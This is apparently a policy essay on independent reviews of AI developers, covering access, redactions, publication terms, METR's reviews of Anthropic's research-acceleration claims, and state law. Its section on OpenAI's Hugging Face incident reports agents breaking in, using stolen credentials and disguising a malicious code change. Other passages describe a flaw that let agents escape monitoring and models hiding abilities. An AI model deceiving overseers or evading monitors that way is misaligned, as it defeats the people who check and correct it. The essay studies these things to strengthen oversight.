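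| "The model failed our hardest cyber test." | How hard did staff try to make it succeed, and which tests did it pass? |
| "Safety scores rose by 12 points." | How much would they rise in any more capable model? |
| "Average performance was below expert level." | What did the best runs achieve? |

Finally, the developer should report a range, including the result under each reasonable scoring method, and show whether its decision would be the same at the most worrying end. If the threshold falls inside the range, the tests don't show whether the model crosses it. A manager under pressure may then treat "uncertain" as "not shown to be dangerous", as Thiokol's managers did the night before the Challenger launch. To prevent this, the developer can commit in its safety framework, before testing, to base its decision on the most worrying end of the range.

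## Access, time and the right to publish

A reviewer can ask for every test run and log, but the developer decides what to hand over. It also decides which staff the reviewer meets, how long the work lasts and often what the reviewer may publish. An honest reviewer can examine everything the developer provides and still wrongly pass a dangerous system, if the evidence of danger was not in that material.

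### Eight visits to a breast-implant factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that roughly 300,000 women received. European rules required an outside certifier to approve its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its documents. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had told staff to hide this from TÜV Rheinland. French regulators discovered the silicone when they inspected the factory in March 2010, and a court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

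TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP could prepare for each one, so eight visits that found no problems were hardly better evidence than one.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it wasn't using the approved silicone. The rules allowed certifiers to make unannounced visits and test products, but in 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that they had no general duty to do either, or to read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because nobody had established that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

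French courts were harder on the certifier. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company maintained that it had done its job properly and that PIP had deceived it too.

Under the European court's rule, a certifier must look harder once it has grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't have to make the checks most likely to provide those grounds. European law has since changed and now requires certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

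Schmitt's argument about invoices also applies to AI. PIP's staff could hide barrels before a visit, but falsifying every purchase record is harder because suppliers and accountants keep copies. An AI developer has similar records that nobody created for the reviewer, such as bills for computing time. If the bills cover 40 runs of a test and the risk report mentions 30, the reviewer can ask about the other 10.

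### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI was far more forthcoming after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but its outside investigators still struggled. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on July 29. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. It also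 covered events only through July 13. OpenAI's reason was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, but the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems afterwards.

The plan allowed two days on site. A day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, bringing the total to six days.

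If the investigators had written their report after two days, without the extra visits, it would probably have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent and not a phase of a project. That agent had coordinated hundreds of others.

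In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

1,300 × 750,000 / 250 = 3.9 million minutes,

or 65,000 hours. Three people reading eight hours a day would finish in a little over seven years.

So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check properly. One agent missed a large part of the data when it drafted a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent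 description. The agent analyzing that transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

The investigators could not rule out that their analysis agents had lied to them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as the analysis agents did, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later comment that the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

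Later tests give some idea of how much such analysis can miss. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several models search transcripts that people had already checked for misbehaviour. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task, but only about 80% of those in which a model hid its abilities. Suppose 20 of 1,300 transcripts contained misbehaviour as hard to spot as hidden abilities. The best models would find about 16, miss about four, and wrongly flag 64 of the other transcripts (5% of 1,280). Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

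One way the investigators checked that their data was complete is worth copying. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. The results indicated that they had well over 95% of the activity by agent, and a little over 90% after allowing for gaps within transcripts. This check is much better than taking the developer's word that a dataset is complete. It could not detect messages sent through other channels, but the investigators thought these were a small minority.

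### What the agreement lets a reviewer publish

A reviewer who finds a problem may not be free to describe it. Almost every review of an unreleased model involves a confidentiality agreement, which forbids the reviewer from disclosing what the developer has shown them. Some agreements also require the developer's approval before anything is published. A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information but not block publication of the rest of the report.

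METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol required approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. In a footnote, METR said that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that the review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

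The footnote's disclosure is commendable, and there is no sign that OpenAI abused its right of approval. But such a right affects what readers can infer even if nobody uses it, because they can't tell whether a developer blocked a critical post. If one was blocked, the published posts are a sample skewed in the developer's favor.

The assessment of several companies that METR published in May 2026 removed the approval step but still allowed bad news to go unreported, because any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether another company joined and withdrew. METR offered this option partly to preserve its working relationships with developers. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims, which it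 considered neither well enough supported nor very relevant. METR admitted to a similar concern about the Hugging Face report, where the investigators worried that a harsh account might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

The terms were tighter in another exercise that summer. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed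 every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". That month, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Two unnamed people said that as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

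Anthropic then published terms that largely matched its promise, at least for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

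METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it approves new partners' reports while those partners learn how its models work, and that it may give SecureBio more freedom later. The power to approve a whole report is much broader than the power to remove dangerous sentences, though there is a case for extra care with this subject because a careless sentence about a pathogen could do harm.

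UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators post permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the researchers' desks and laptops better than their legal position, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home.

### OpenAI's terms

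On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. The table lists the main terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they interview |
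| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of what it learns |

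Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Those grounds could cover almost any refusal, though each could also be a good reason.

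The rules on interviews are stricter. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Say an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if it has access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits the report.

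This rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers misremember and pass on rumours. But an employee with bad news now has to go through the company to speak to an outsider. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says it was because of how he communicated with METR. The people with the most useful information are probably the least likely to volunteer it this way.

OpenAI defends its approach by saying that each assessor gets what its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data, unreleased models and discussions with researchers. The company says this lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In response to criticism, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask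 to meet staff who aren't on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also ties the programme to its commitments under the White House accord of September 29, a voluntary agreement on outside checks.

That accord requires less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalls asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them access, and says nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance, but his description matches the published terms.

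The terms also fall short of what METR proposed in October. METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. It planned to assess alignment by analysing a developer's internal incidents and examining whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than that plan.

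A narrow scope can still produce good work. Within its one training run, METR chooses its own priorities, samples the model at different stages and can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. It may learn more this way than it would from a brief review of the whole company. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If all four report that they found nothing alarming, OpenAI could truthfully say that four outside organisations had examined its systems, and many people would assume that this covered questions the four had never examined.

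### Security and embarrassment

Developers have reason to keep some information secret, because a description of a working attack helps attackers and details of how a model was trained help competitors. They also worry that evaluators will pass what they learn to a rival, so some have discussed having employees watch embedded teams or barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR still reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information.

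A security redaction removes information that would help a reader do harm or copy the technology, while an embarrassing redaction removes information that would only lower the reader's opinion of the developer. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, for example, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The steps for exploiting the flaw belong in a private report, at least until OpenAI has fixed it. It would help the public judge OpenAI's safety to know that the flaw existed, how long it lasted and whether anyone confirmed the repair, and these facts would be of little use to an attacker after the repair.

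Some redactions fall in between. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed details of how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. A competitor might want those details, but so would anyone trying to work out whether the next model will behave the same way. The parties can often convey the meaning without revealing the secret. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in public, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. A developer could likewise let a reviewer give a range instead of an exact figure.

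When the two sides disagree, it helps to ask whether the developer would have hidden the same fact if it had been flattering. A company that advertises monitoring 99% of its agents' actions can't easily claim that the figure is a trade secret when it falls to 70%. An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for the redactions and any material disagreement. This would help most with the mixed cases, provided the developer doesn't also choose that reviewer.

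### Terms to settle before the review

Reviewers are in the strongest position before they start, when the developer still wants to announce the review. An agreement could include these terms:

1. *Refused requests.* The reviewer keeps a dated log of every request for data, systems or interviews that the developer refused, narrowed or delayed, with its reasons. The report includes the log, with secrets removed.
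2. *Unannounced requests.* The reviewer may ask without warning for records chosen at random, and the developer must supply them within a day.
3. *Interviews.* The reviewer chooses whom to interview, and no manager attends. The developer may name topics that are off limits, but not people.
4. *Time.* If important data arrives late, the deadline moves by the same number of days.
5. *Redactions.* The developer may remove information only for reasons listed in the agreement. The report states how many redactions there are, the reason for each, and whether they affect the conclusions.
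6. *Disagreements.* The developer has 14 days to correct errors and add a reply. The reviewer may then publish, including any dispute about a redaction.
7. *Withdrawal.* If either side ends the review early, both may say so and give their reasons.

Random requests are cheap for what they reveal. If 5% of a developer's incident records contain something worrying and the reviewer reads 60 picked at random, the probability of seeing at least one is

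1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The calculation assumes that the worrying records are still in the archive and that the reviewer recognises them. If the developer picks the records, the reviewer may learn nothing even from 600 clean ones. The checks that exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat were unannounced.

METR's recent reports already include a version of the fifth term. The Hugging Face report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. In its March 2026 review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw the full text and judged Anthropic's redactions on criteria that included their scope and whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them. Such statements depend on what the reviewer considers important. METR says that the companies removed several interesting supporting details from its May report without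 triggering a warning, which is why a count of redactions would help.

Developers will object that a log of refusals makes ordinary caution look like concealment. Reviewers do sometimes ask for things they don't need, so a long log could reflect a reviewer who asked for too much. Publishing the reasons beside each request mostly solves this problem, because readers can see, for example, that the developer refused to share customers' medical records but supplied everything about the model. Demanding terms may also lead developers to invite nobody, or to choose an evaluator who asks for less. METR has accepted weaker terms than it wanted for roughly this reason, and because reviews are voluntary, it may have had little choice.

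## A worked case: outside reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research

During 2026, METR repeatedly examined Anthropic's claim that AI was not yet automating or accelerating research enough to be dangerous. METR saw much more of the company's evidence in the autumn than in the spring, so the case shows how much a reviewer's verdict can depend on what the developer shares.

The claim matters because of a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. It can put off that work as long as it finds that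 it hasn't reached the threshold.

Faster research is risky because it can speed itself up, leaving people less time to check each model before it helps build the next. A better model does more of the work on its successor, which arrives sooner and does even more. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months and needs two months to test it. If training becomes twice as fast and testing doesn't, the tests take up two-thirds of the time between models instead of one-third.

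### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The company argued that these models could not fully automate research in AI or other key fields, so the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

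METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, sent to Anthropic on April 27, examines the survey closely. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the risk could still have been well above very low.

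In fact, five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

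Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers were alarming. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though METR had only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only one kind of answer can distort a result even without pressure. Suppose a fifth of the employees misread the question and would have given the opposite answer if they had understood it. About one of the five alarming answers would be a mistake, and the follow-up would correct it. About two of the 11 reassuring answers would also be mistakes, but nobody would find them. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking everyone to explain their answer.

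Employees could also see which answer would cause trouble. The survey's title named ASL-4, the next safety level in Anthropic's framework, and according to its first line, their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do. METR's own randomised trials with software developers had also made it doubt that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

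METR's objections to the argument would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for every other field, without arguing that AI research would become dangerous first. It had also treated full automation as the outcome to rule out. METR pointed out that AI could make progress dramatically faster without full automation, by taking over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

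### Agreeing with a badly supported conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

The verdict seems right, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. METR could therefore conclude in April that the risk was very low, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic had good enough evidence to say so in February. A reviewer can give separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is true and whether the developer had shown it to be true when it made its decision. METR did something close to this by rating Anthropic's reasoning separately from how far METR agreed with each claim.

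The review also led to corrections. METR wrote a second version, assuming that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the improvements to the model's tools. METR advised readers to use the original version because it covered the report as Anthropic had first written it. Readers of a review that covered only the corrected text would not learn that the report had needed correcting.

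### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, after four revisions of its safety framework. According to ai.rud.is, the report was 186 pages long, and in it Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

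This statement was easier to test than the one in February, because it concerned the pace of research rather than whether a model could replace a person. It was also much closer to the threshold, so a modest error could change the answer.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report. METR reviewed the report as part of a larger project it was already working on with the company, so it also saw the private version.

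METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, and that it was plausible they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because crossing the threshold means that research has become fast enough to require stronger precautions, not that any existing model is about to cause a disaster.

METR also criticised Anthropic's public report, saying it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This fits the definition of a masked risk for anyone outside the company, because the evidence for a faster pace was in material they couldn't see.

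This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company itself gave METR the private report and the data that led to the criticism. Its staff were also estimating a rapidly changing speed from indicators that specialists still interpret differently. A sincere employee choosing among several uncertain estimates could easily have settled on one below the threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

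From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something would soon slow this progress. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, figures on staffing and computing power, and internal survey results. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic set some sensitive topics off limits in advance and withheld a small amount of relevant data.

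METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV reports that METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty about this estimate but still believed the pace had doubled.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Across that interval, one year brings 18 to 34 months of progress at the earlier rate. A threshold of two years of progress in one year falls inside that range, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

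The result also depends on which models the calculation includes. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The August report couldn't have used scores from models that didn't exist yet. METR's October figure alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about July, and METR judged the July models separately.

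METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though this figure was very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers rather than working alone, a possibility METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in the spring. By the autumn, a survey about whether AI could replace a researcher might still have produced reassuring answers while the pace of progress doubled.

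### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

Anthropic and METR measured speed against different baselines. As Benzinga describes it, Anthropic compared the speed of its research in August with what it would have been without AI. METR's estimate compares the current pace with an earlier one, and AI caused only part of the difference.

Suppose the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by

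2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

By this calculation, Anthropic could be making two years' progress in one even though AI had not doubled its speed. If the overall pace was 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same method gives multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.1. The calculation ignores whatever help AI was already giving in 2024 and 2025, and including it would raise the multipliers somewhat.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold can therefore depend on which comparison is used. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had, though this was only her own reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Someone applying the stricter comparison could reasonably disagree. A developer can avoid this dispute by stating the baseline when it sets the threshold.

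### How far to trust the estimate

METR may have overstated the acceleration. The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look better. On the other hand, AI may take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would slow progress much within a year. But it had little confidence in that finding because its view of these obstacles changed several times during the project.

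METR gave little weight to the most dramatic number it received. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because one person's productivity is not the company's. If AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at half the job, such as writing code, but doesn't shorten the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job takes

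0.5 + 0.5 / 12 ≈ 0.54

of the time it used to take. The researcher is then only about 1.8 times faster overall.

METR had also distrusted a staff survey in the spring that pointed to low risk, so its scepticism doesn't seem to depend on which conclusion a survey favours. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds are less likely to have been looking for the answer they found. But one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and METR's donors may have their own views about the dangers of AI.

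Normally, outsiders could get past such questions by looking at the evidence, but in this case Anthropic removed most of it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and provide a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

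The table compares the terms of this project with those of two earlier reviews.

| Subject of METR's work | What it saw beyond the public report | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, monitoring results and an internal review | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, August report | The internal version of the report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
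| Pace of research, August to October | Scores of unreleased models, training figures and about 15 interviews | Redact | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after comments from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. They had seen little secret material, so there was little to remove. Once METR gained access to the most valuable data, it could reach a better-informed conclusion but show readers much less of its reasoning. Three projects on different subjects can't establish a rule, but developers will probably always be most protective of the data that reveals most about their progress.

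Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, gave a longer defence, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

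This argument is reasonable for hiding the causes of the speed-up, but weaker for hiding facts that show only how fast Anthropic is moving, such as additional estimates of the overall pace. NDTV reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the speed-up. Outsiders can't tell how many of those estimates would have revealed a method.

McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His agreement is some support for METR, because companies usually don't want to hear that they may have crossed their own safety thresholds. But Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the finding, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and news that its models were improving twice as fast might attract investors.

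He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety framework and new steps to strengthen safety and security. That analysis would be most useful if Anthropic answered the threshold question directly, named the baseline, and explained what had changed since the August report.

### What each reader could have found

Someone who read only the February report would have believed that all 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. The model's public system card showed that five had first answered differently. A reviewer had to ask Anthropic to learn about the missing answer, the lowest option and the survey's title, but needed nothing beyond correspondence. Those details showed that the survey could not support the conclusion.

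Someone who read only the public August report would have believed that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster but had not doubled its speed. They could not have checked this against published benchmark scores. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The faster trend became clear only with the unreleased models. The report's reader would have been right, as far as METR can tell, that catastrophic risk was low, but may have been wrong about the doubling threshold for the 12 weeks until METR published its review. At twice the old pace, those 12 weeks would produce about as much progress as 24 weeks used to.

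Even after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, METR could say only that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had committed in advance to act on the most worrying end of the 95% interval, the October range of 1.5 to 2.8 would have required the stronger precautions immediately, though perhaps too early.

Better access for METR also doesn't let anyone else check METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Anthropic could also let a second organisation read all 100 pages and publish its own verdict on whether the hidden evidence supports those conclusions. The public still wouldn't see that evidence, but would no longer have to rely on one organisation's reading of it.

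## What laws and standards require of reviewers

For most of 2026, developers and reviewers set the terms of AI reviews between themselves. Illinois and California passed laws that summer that set some of these terms, but the laws' main rules for reviewers don't apply before 2028. The European Union has a code that companies can choose to sign, and six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

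Five questions help in judging these laws and standards: who picks the reviewer, who pays the reviewer, what the reviewer has to establish, who publishes the findings, and what happens if the reviewer wrongly passes the developer.

### An annual audit in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require developers that make the largest models and have over $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires this.

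The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. However, the developer can still rehire a lenient firm every year.

The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Few reviewers have this right today. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

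The auditor only has to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules, which mainly require it to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer with weak thresholds can therefore pass honestly. If it loosens a threshold, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so the change can take effect before anyone outside knows about it.

The Act's definitions also leave room for reframing. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which are the same limits as in California's SB 53. A model that helped with 20 separate attacks, each killing ten people, could contribute to 200 deaths without any one attack reaching either limit.

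Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The Act also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

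The developer also publishes the audit. It receives the report first and has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to state officials. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. But the developer can require the auditor to keep information confidential, so an auditor who thinks a redaction is misleading may be unable to object publicly.

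Anthropic has proposed giving reviewers more freedom than this. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), quotes the company's suggested rules. The developer would still choose the evaluator, but the evaluator would publish its own review, judge whether the redactions were appropriate, and be free to criticise how the developer behaved during the review.

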